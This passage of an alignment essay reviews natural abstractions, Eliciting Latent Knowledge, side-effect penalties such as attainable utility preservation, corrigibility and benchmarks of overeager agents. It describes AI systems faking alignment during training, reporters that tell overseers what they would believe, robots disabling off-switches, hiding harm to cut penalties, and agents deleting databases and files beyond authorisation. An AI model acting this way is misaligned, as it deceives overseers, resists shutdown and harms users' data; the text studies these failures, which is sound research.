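A 100-bit advantage for "good" may also be an overestimate. One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that a system that predicts people well will have concepts of what various groups say about values. Feedback based on what people say will probably fit one of those concepts best. If that concept is as simple as "good", there is no window.

The rater is often no longer a person. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language-model judges. A single judge probably makes more consistent mistakes than a crowd of people, and consistent mistakes are easier for the trained system to learn.

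Developers also choose between training methods by trying them, so the proxy problem recurs in that choice. Suppose they build 100 systems, of which 80 visibly misbehave, ten pursue what is good and ten pursue approval. They discard the 80, but the other 20 all look fine, so developers cannot tell which of them pursue approval. Wentworth thought this failure was the most likely.

### When the concept first serves deception

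A natural concept of human values could make some training failures less likely. Developers worry that training will leave a system with a crude approximation of the intended goal, as evolution left humans with a taste for sugar. If the intended goal is a natural abstraction, the accurate concept is already available to the system, so training is less likely to produce a crude one.

This argument doesn't cover a system that has acquired some unrelated goal and also understands the intended one. Such a system could act on the intended goal throughout training to keep its own goal from being changed, and it would get excellent scores. A good understanding of what its trainers want would make the pretence easier. The order of events matters because, if the system's own goal forms first, further feedback may reward it for understanding the trainers better without changing that goal.

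In the 2008 discussion, Yudkowsky also doubted that such a system would form the right concept. A system that needs people's cooperation will find it useful to have a category for whatever wins their approval. That category naturally includes bribes, flattery and appeals to religious authority as well as honest good deeds. The system has no practical reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts, because facts they don't know can't affect what they do.

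This argument works well for a system that learns about people only in order to handle them. It works less well for language models, which learn from text where people constantly argue about what they would think if they knew more. A model can predict those arguments more easily if it has some idea of where they lead.

Another review of *Alignment By Default* suggested that a learner might arrive at a hypothesis that predicts everything it can observe but treats the user as an actor with completely alien values who only pretends to be an ordinary person. No observation of the user could refute this. The reviewer worried that the learner could come to trust such a hypothesis because its predictions were accurate, and that relying on it could then lead to a catastrophe. Wentworth thought there were good reasons to expect this to matter little, but the example shows that accurate predictions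 alone don't determine what a system should pursue.

### Setting the target directly

If feedback can't reliably make a system pursue the intended goal, engineers might edit the system directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". The search is a process inside the system that looks for a plan to achieve a given goal. Engineers would find this process and the system's concept of the intended goal, then rewire the search to use that concept as its goal.

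The strategy assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that there is a concept to find, and that training produces a general-purpose search that can accept different goals. If both assumptions hold, the strategy eliminates the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives the system a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue, but someone still has to choose the right target.

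Wentworth expected that engineers would have to build the target from the system's concepts, and guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to set the target repeatedly during training, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge before they intervened. He didn't think the strategy was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

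Researchers disagree about whether capable systems contain such a search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic pointed out that a system limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, in which case most of its skill would lie in coming up with those ten. Changing how it ranks them would achieve little if all ten served the old goal.

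Another commenter gave the example of a chess engine, whose shortcuts for judging a position all serve the goal of winning. If the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at one time, those shortcuts and the engine's tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, helps a search find its way to any point. People also take on new goals all the time. As part of one job, a colleague of his found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. A search that can take on new goals like this calls itself for each smaller problem, so engineers would need to replace only the outermost goal.

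The critic accepted that a system could work like this but expected real ones to be more specialised. That seems likely, and it would make a retargeted system worse at its new goal than at its old one. One participant thought an inefficient system that pursued human values would be good enough if engineers could retarget all the powerful systems. If some developers declined to retarget theirs, those systems would have an advantage over the retargeted ones.

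Interpretability researchers have developed some of what the strategy needs. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes to cheese. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often send the mouse to a place they chose by editing those parts. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a strong chess network represents moves it might make later in the game. In language models, researchers can use steering to strengthen a value or weaken a villainous character. None of these researchers has located a general-purpose search in a large language model or given one a new target in this work.

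The concept may also be hard to identify. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that the tools must identify it robustly, and that concepts of what people care about could exist and still be very fuzzy. Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview suggests that the tools need much more work. Biologists say that an *E. coli* bacterium tracks whether the sugar around it is increasing and tries to reach more. They can simulate the chemistry, but they have no general way to derive the goal from it. The bacterium has about 4,400 genes, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers.

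### Whether a system reports what it knows

Engineers would need these methods less if they could ask a system what it knew and trust the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the problem of getting trustworthy answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, the system must keep track of what is happening in the room, including things the camera misses. Its developers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. A direct translator looks up the answer in the system's own model of the room. A human simulator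 works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Developers who are fooled in the third case would label it "yes", and training would penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no". They can stage some thefts and label those correctly, but a capable system may detect tricks that no human investigator could. This is the proxy problem again, because the system could learn to report what people would believe instead of what is true, just as it could learn to pursue what raters approve instead of what is good.

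ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a method if there is even one plausible story in which it fails. For example, favouring the shorter reporter can fail if the system models the room with concepts utterly unlike ours. The direct translator then needs a dictionary from those concepts to "diamond", which could be longer than a complete model of a human viewer. As systems become more capable, the dictionary might keep growing, while the model of the viewer would stay the same length.

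If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, this scenario can't happen. The system will have something close to our concept of a diamond, and the dictionary will stay short no matter how capable the system becomes.

Developers would still have to get the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The simulator could also be very short, because a system that predicts people well already contains a model of a human viewer, and the simulator only has to find that model and report what the viewer would believe. The hypothesis therefore implies that an honest reporter is possible and fairly simple, but not that training will select it. Developers might do better with a system that had learned about vaults but very little about people, though such a system would be useless for questions about what people value.

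### Experiments with human-like representations

The idea behind *Alignment By Default* also implies that if a learner already represents the world as people do, it should need less feedback to learn what they value. Researchers can test this in small systems. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, did so with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver.

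Their learner treats similar actions as having similar value. In one version, it predicts the scores of new actions from the scores $y$ of familiar ones by

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ contains the similarities among the familiar actions and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. With a single familiar action, the prediction is just the similarity times the score. Suppose people rate stealing the quarter 40 points below neutral. If the learner represents cheating the taxi driver as 0.7 similar, it predicts a score 28 points below neutral and avoids it. If it represents the two as only 0.1 similar, it predicts 4 points below, and may have to try cheating the driver to find out how bad that is.

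Wynn and colleagues compared similarities from 20 language models with people's judgements and found modest correlations, from 0.06 to 0.40. They then used each model's similarities in a learner that chose among ten actions at a time and received a score based on human ratings. It learned on 25 actions, then chose among another 25 without further feedback.

Learners with more human-like similarities made better choices. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and average score on the new actions was 0.63. The correlation was also positive for fairness, honesty, loyalty and five other qualities. The exception was the difficulty of an action, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. While the learners were still receiving feedback, the correlations were weaker, between 0.08 and 0.36.

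Wynn and colleagues ran a control experiment to check whether human similarity judgments were simply better for every task. They built a learner that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. On new actions, it made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000, compared with about 18 for a learner that used human judgments. When the score depended on description length instead of morality, the length-based learner did better than the other during training, as expected, but slightly worse on new actions. The control therefore does not fully rule out the possibility that human judgments are better in general.

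These experiments support the claim that shared concepts make values easier to learn, but they used little variety and a lot of feedback. The learner got 1,000 scores for 25 actions, or about 40 each, and the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. When nine large language models chose actions directly, nearly all their choices were acceptable from the start, and the correlation with average score fell to 0.1. The experiments also can't detect the proxy problem, because they defined a good action by its average rating, so a learner that pursued approval would have got exactly the same results.

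Later work has examined what happens when developers train a language model on one value at a time. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started with 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four models on individual values and tested each trained version in situations where two values conflict. If $a$ is how often a model supports some other value before training and $a'$ how often it does afterwards, they measured the spread as

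$$G = \begin{cases}(a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

For instance, a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

Training on a value consistently increased support for it, but also changed support for other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal representations of the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could exceed about 0.89, because training on one value, such as honesty, may affect another, such as loyalty, more than the reverse.

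A correlation of 0.45 would help a developer choose which values to train together, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a side effect few people would have predicted. They also found that different models arranged the 66 values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is some evidence that the models share concepts of what people value, though they all learned from human text.

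### Whether current training can aim a system at all

Yudkowsky doubts that current training can make a system pursue a concept its developers choose, even a simple one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that training on a score doesn't produce a system that pursues the score or what it measures. Like Soares, he used evolution as his example. He also argued that rewards and training errors can at best tie a system's goals to its inputs, and that nobody knows how to use them to make those goals refer to particular things in the world.

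Wentworth agrees with him about ordinary training but still considers natural abstractions important, because they would let engineers bypass training and set the target directly.

Others think training works much better than this. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution could only select genes and could not directly correct thoughts, whereas developers choose the training examples and can adjust every connection in a network after each one. Belrose and Pope also expect systems to learn human values early, before they can sustain a long deception, because moral judgements are everywhere in the training text.

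The success of single-value training and the ease with which a few good examples reverse emergent misalignment give the optimists some support. But a system that pursued approval would also pass these tests, since they mostly check for conduct that a judge can recognise as good. More informative tests would use feedback that is wrong in ways the system can detect.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, which made many mistakes that GPT-4 could have avoided. If GPT-4 had only learned to imitate its teacher, it would have repeated those mistakes. Instead, on standard language tasks, it closed about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it closed only about a tenth of the gap.

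## Tasks that need bounded side effects

An AI system that did one job and left everything else alone might not need a reliable concept of human values. Yudkowsky's usual example is to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular, on a plate and then stop. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the system would have to invent the technology. But the goal concerns only fruit and a plate, and the system could reach it without any view about justice or the good life.

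It is hard to make a system stop once it has finished its task. Suppose the system gets one point if the strawberries match and none otherwise. When it finishes, it assigns a 99.9% probability to a match, and a better microscope would raise that to 99.99%. Nothing in the goal counts against building the microscope, or against locking the room so that nobody eats the strawberries. The usual proposal for discouraging such actions is to penalise the system for side effects.

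### What counts as a side effect

The system can't avoid changing the world. Its laboratory will warm the air outside, and because weather is chaotic, that warming eventually changes which storms happen and when. A storm delays people on their way home, which can change which children they have. Almost none of this should count as a side effect, but poisoning a river should, and the obvious difference is that people would object to the poisoning.

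If "side effect" depends on human values, even the modest aim of bounding side effects requires a concept of human values, which it was meant to avoid. If "side effect" is instead a natural concept, the system may already have it, and a few examples might be enough to pick it out. For instance, ten examples that each rule out half of the remaining candidates would single out one concept among a thousand.

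The first possibility is less discouraging than it seems. To leave a forest alone, a system needs the concept "forest", but it doesn't need to know how people rank forests against housing. It needs concepts of the things people value, and Wentworth thinks those things are probably natural abstractions. It can partly do without knowing how people rank them, and he is agnostic about whether that ranking is a natural abstraction.

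A system that limits its side effects still needs some ranking of outcomes by human values, because every plan affects something. Building a laboratory, for example, uses electricity, land and somebody's time. The system has to compare values to judge that a humming electrical transformer is acceptable and a dammed river is not. But rough comparisons would be enough for a cautious system that rejected any plan that wasn't clearly harmless.

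### Counting the states that remain reachable

Some researchers have tried to avoid the dilemma by measuring side effects without referring to values. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with two robots. One has to cross a room quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest path. The other has to make an omelette. Neither robot can repair what it breaks, but the first can go around the vase, while the second has to break eggs to complete its task.

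Their robot receives the task reward $r$ minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the robot's action, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should be small enough that the robot will break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

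For $d$, they propose relative reachability, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr).$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ is how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can reach $y$ from $x$ and 0 if it can't.

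In a room of three squares by three, the robot starts in the middle of the left side, its destination is in the middle of the right side, and there is a vase in the centre. The robot can be in any of the other eight squares while the vase is intact, and in any of the nine once it is broken. It can reach all 17 of these states from the start. If it walks through the vase, it can no longer reach the eight states in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is $8\beta/17$, or about $0.47\beta$.

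The straight route takes two moves and the detour takes four. Suppose the robot earns one point for arriving, less 0.4% for each move. The detour then lowers its score by only 0.008 points, while breaking the vase lowers it by 0.094 when $\beta = 0.2$, so the robot takes the detour.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that it never has to pursue. The penalty is the amount by which an action changes how well the robot could pursue them:

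$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the score the robot could get on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The robot then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the real task and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$.

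Many goals depend on the same conditions, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue many goals will often protect its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. In small grid-based test worlds, Turner and colleagues gave the robot auxiliary goals with random scores, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

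In the room with the vase, suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1. A patient robot would go to the best state it could reach and stay there. The best of 17 random scores averages about 0.944, and the best of the nine that remain after the vase breaks averages 0.9, which is 4.7% less. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value used in most of the experiments, the two measures give roughly the following:

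| Route | Reward for arriving | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0.992 | 0.094 | 0.03 |
| Around the vase | 0.984 | 0 | Less than 0.01 |

Under either measure, the robot takes the detour.

However, neither measure contains any information about vases. Every number in the table would stay the same if we replaced the vase with a dry leaf that crumbles underfoot, or with a sleeping mouse. If the robot had to crush either the leaf or the mouse, the two options would score the same on both measures.

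The measures also handle quantity badly. Suppose a room contains many vases and we ignore the robot's position. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the robot can still reach, so under relative reachability the total penalty for breaking $k$ vases is

$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. This is better than a penalty based only on whether the robot can restore the original state, which would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. But after breaking ten vases, the robot has little reason to avoid breaking an eleventh.

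AUP with random goals has a different problem in large worlds. Twenty vases, each whole or broken, have about a million possible arrangements. If a goal scores each arrangement at random, breaking one vase rules out half of them but lowers the best available score by only about a millionth. An ordinary step has a larger effect, because it changes how soon the robot can get anywhere. So AUP's success with five random goals in a tiny world is weak evidence that it would work in a laboratory, let alone on a planet.

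Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals related to the robot's surroundings, such as handling vases or keeping the floor clean. Either remedy would probably help, but somebody has to choose the weights or the goals, and would base that choice on what people value.

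### Compared with what?

A side effect is a difference from some baseline, and the choice of baseline can cause strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer while a robot crosses the room on an unrelated errand. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. A strawberry-copying system with the same baseline might stop the staff from eating their lunch.

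A better baseline might be the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted, but this baseline can lead the robot to undo its own work. Suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The robot lifts the vase off and collects its reward. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot puts it back on the belt. Similarly, the strawberry system might make its copy, earn its point and then destroy the copy before the copy could affect anything else.

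Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the robot has already done. This removes the reason to undo good work. They tested their method, several altered versions of it and relative reachability in five small worlds:

| Method | Crate that can get stuck | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase to rescue | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
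| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only lost abilities | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to relative reachability, which used the older baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues found that it avoided the sushi and vase problems with the step-by-step baseline, but they didn't test that version on the off-switch. They also found that agents with penalties based on the starting state left the off-switch alone, which conflicts with the third row, so implementation details matter.

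Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. If a robot driver does nothing for a few seconds on a winding road, the car crashes. When the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee over the passengers makes no difference, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a baseline that might work better, taken from a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy. It is what would happen if the agent handed every decision to a person. This is sensible for a car but less useful for the strawberry, since a person in charge of the laboratory's machines wouldn't know what to do with them.

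### Effects that reach far away

Wentworth's account of abstraction offers another way to distinguish river pollution from warm air. In the AXRP interview, he argues that people care about impact on large-scale things, not on the rattling of air molecules. If researchers had a robust definition of abstraction, they could use it to define impact robustly.

Since he ties abstraction to information that matters far away, an effect would count when it changes that information. One way to write this is

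$$\text{impact}(a) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(F \mid a)\,\|\,P(F \mid \varnothing)\bigr),$$

where $F$ stands for everything sufficiently far away, and the KL divergence again measures how different two sets of probabilities are. This deals neatly with the weather. The laboratory's warm air will change next year's storms, but nobody can predict how, so an observer would forecast the same range of storms with or without it. The poisoned river changes the forecast for every town downstream.

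But this formula assigns more impact to a ship sounding its horn in a crowded harbour than to the death of a hermit whom nobody visits, which is plainly wrong. The horn changes what happens for miles around, as people look up, dogs bark and babies wake, while the death changes nothing beyond the hermit's valley.

Including time in the measure of distance would give a system a reason to conceal the harm it did. After a week the horn has left hardly a trace, while the hermit is still dead. But his death would count only if someone found him and the news reached his relatives, so hiding the body would lower the penalty.

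AUP does better here. Once the hermit is dead, nobody can teach him chess or buy his carvings, whether or not anyone knows he died. The horn leaves almost every goal as achievable as before. AUP therefore penalizes the death more than the horn, and concealing the death doesn't reduce the penalty.

Wentworth described the two ideas as directly related. In a large world most things are far away, so most goals concern distant things, and an average over many goals will pick out the information that travels far. This is why the two ideas usually agree. The hermit is an exception because many possible goals involve him even though almost no information about him leaves the valley.

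A defender of natural abstractions could drop the reference to distance and use natural latents instead. The hermit's pulse, his breathing and the warmth of his skin are each nearly enough to show whether he is alive. "Alive" is therefore close to a natural latent even if nobody is watching, and a system could count every change to such a variable as an effect. But "the horn sounded" also qualifies, since any listener in the harbour could report it. A system may be able to use the theory to identify candidate side effects, but the theory provides no basis for treating the death as worse than the noise.

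### When the task itself is a big change

Wentworth was fairly optimistic about telling a system not to mess up the rest of the world, and he thought attainable utility preservation (AUP) would more or less work. But he complained that a machine limited to low-impact actions can't do much that is interesting.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had asked about a system that works out how to make new materials. Wentworth supposed that the material had such unusual properties that making it required tiny machines and an enormous amount of energy. An unrestricted system might cover the Earth in solar panels, because nobody thought to forbid it. A low-impact system would make as little of the material as it could. Filan suggested gradually raising the limit on impact until the system made enough. Wentworth replied that if people planned to build new industries with the material, that would be a huge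 impact too, and the system would try to prevent it.

This objection depends partly on the baseline. A system that compares the world with one in which it never acted would have a reason to interfere with the new industries. With the step-by-step baseline, the system incurs a penalty when it hands over the material, and would incur a further one if it interfered afterwards. It would still have a reason to withhold the material if it predicted what people would do with it.

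The strawberry task avoids the problem only because nobody needs two identical strawberries. The technology for making them would transform medicine, and a system that counted that transformation as a side effect would have to keep its methods secret. To let people benefit, the designers must either tell the system which large consequences they want, or leave that decision to people and ask the system only to hand over the technology and answer questions about it honestly. In the second case, the system would need to accept people's decisions about what came next.

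### Corrigibility as a natural concept

Corrigibility would help with both the strawberry and the material, because people could stop a corrigible system whenever it did something they hadn't foreseen. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a corrigible system as one that helps people get what they want without pushing them, and said it would be great if corrigibility turned out to be "actually a thing". Yudkowsky has some hope of this too, according to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*.

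Many kinds of minds would plausibly form the concept "helper that lets its maker fix it". Any agent that builds helpers, whether it wants paperclips or a good society, will sometimes make mistakes in building them and will want to be able to correct those mistakes. A capable AI system that designs other systems would therefore have a use for the concept even if it had never met a person.

The off-switch experiment also gives some support. In its small world, the robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch. A robot that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost all of them, and full AUP penalises that increase heavily. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, although none of its auxiliary goals mentions people or obedience. This works only if AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses, and measures them several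 steps ahead.

But AUP penalises the robot for changing what would happen if it did nothing. If a person is reaching for the off switch, AUP discourages the robot from stopping them, because it would be switched off if it did nothing. But if a person asks the robot to shut itself down safely, AUP penalises it for complying, because it would otherwise stay on. A corrigible robot would accept shutdown in both cases. AUP therefore encourages a kind of passivity that only partly overlaps with corrigibility.

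Corrigibility also depends on who gives the correction. The strawberry system should accept shutdown by its operators, but perhaps not by a burglar who wants the equipment. Who counts as an operator depends on contracts, job titles and laws. An outsider could learn these, as it could learn about marriage, but they are details of human society that can't be derived from the mathematics of helpers.

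A more serious difficulty is that Wentworth's description includes "what they want". If a person asks for a plan and the system leaves out an awkward fact, it may be sparing them irrelevant detail or manipulating them, depending on what they would want to know. Yudkowsky considers corrigibility heavily reflective, as explained earlier, and this is one place where the system seems to need facts about people. For a narrow task, though, it may not need many. For example, an assistant can learn what its employer wants to know about strawberries without learning the employer's broader goals in life.

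Wentworth also worried that corrigibility makes it too easy for researchers to fool themselves, because they can hide the hard parts inside a phrase like "without pushing", whereas someone working on learning all of human values can't avoid noticing them. This worry is a good reason to test proposed definitions on awkward cases, but it isn't evidence that corrigibility has no simple core.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

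AI agents now carry out small versions of the strawberry task every day, when people ask them to tidy a folder or answer an email and expect them to leave everything else alone. Sometimes the agents change other things too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased a company's production database and the backup stored beside it.

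A set of 500 test scenarios measures whether agents limit their side effects. In one, a user asks for a quick clean-up of a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. One agent deleted everything, and a test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success.

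*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports similar failures in office work. It defines a side effect by permission instead of reachability. If $W$ is the set of changes an agent makes and $A$ is the set the user has authorised, including minor bookkeeping, the collateral damage is

$$W \setminus A,$$

meaning every change in $W$ that isn't in $A$. In 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change. The rates ranged from 5.5% for the most careful model to 25.9% for the least careful, although all the models completed most of their tasks.

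This definition includes side effects that the measures for robots would miss, such as a comment on a colleague's ticket that the user never asked for. The comment is easy to delete, so it barely affects what anyone can reach. However, somebody has to write out $A$ for every task, which is feasible for 201 tasks with emails, calendars and tickets but not for an invention whose steps nobody can foresee.

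People mostly agreed on what the user had authorised. Three annotators who hadn't written the benchmark judged a sample of changes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no majority on some others. They also thought that 10 of the 13 requests meant to be ambiguous did need a question. So "what the user authorised" seems to be a concept that people largely share, though they dispute some cases. This is encouraging for the prospect of a system learning it, but agreement among humans doesn't show that an AI system would form the same concept.

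The agents that overstepped may have lacked this concept, or they may have had it and not acted on it. Qu and colleagues provide some evidence by running 76 scenarios twice, once with a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do and once without it. The table gives the share of runs in which the coding agent Claude Code overstepped:

| Underlying model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
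|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The agents could follow a boundary when they had it in writing. When it wasn't written down, they had to work it out, and they either got it wrong or didn't try. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they randomly varied the wording, the files and several other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

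The software around the model mattered even more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The model presumably had the same concepts in both. But frequent confirmation requests would also restrain a model with no concept of authorisation, so the comparison is better evidence of how to prevent the damage than of what causes it.

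The office tasks are more informative about the cause. Every model was told to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking on 38.8% of ambiguous requests. The rate was 10.6% when the items involved were more or less independent and 76.1% when they belonged to a structure such as an email thread or a series of meetings. The models usually asked when the ambiguity was easy to see, which suggests that they had the concept and would use it, but often did not detect that it applied.

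Telling three models to confirm changes first reduced their violations by 52–71% and the share of tasks they completed by 13–17 percentage points. This doesn't show that they got better at recognising the boundary, since a model that always asks will never overstep. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that, in tasks kept out of training, none of its training methods taught small models to ask when it was unclear which contact a user meant. This is evidence against the hope that any system will learn the concept from a few examples, though larger models may do better.

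Coding agents did worse still on *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), where they completed over 95.1% of tasks on average but only 37.0% without causing harm. The benchmark's scenarios were selected to bring out this failure, so ordinary use is probably much safer.

Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by showing a model the record of one of its own runs, with no task to finish, and asking which actions the user had authorised. If the model identified deleting the passwords as unauthorised, it would have had the concept but failed to apply it while working. If it didn't, it would need a better concept, and a stronger motive to respect the user's limits wouldn't help.
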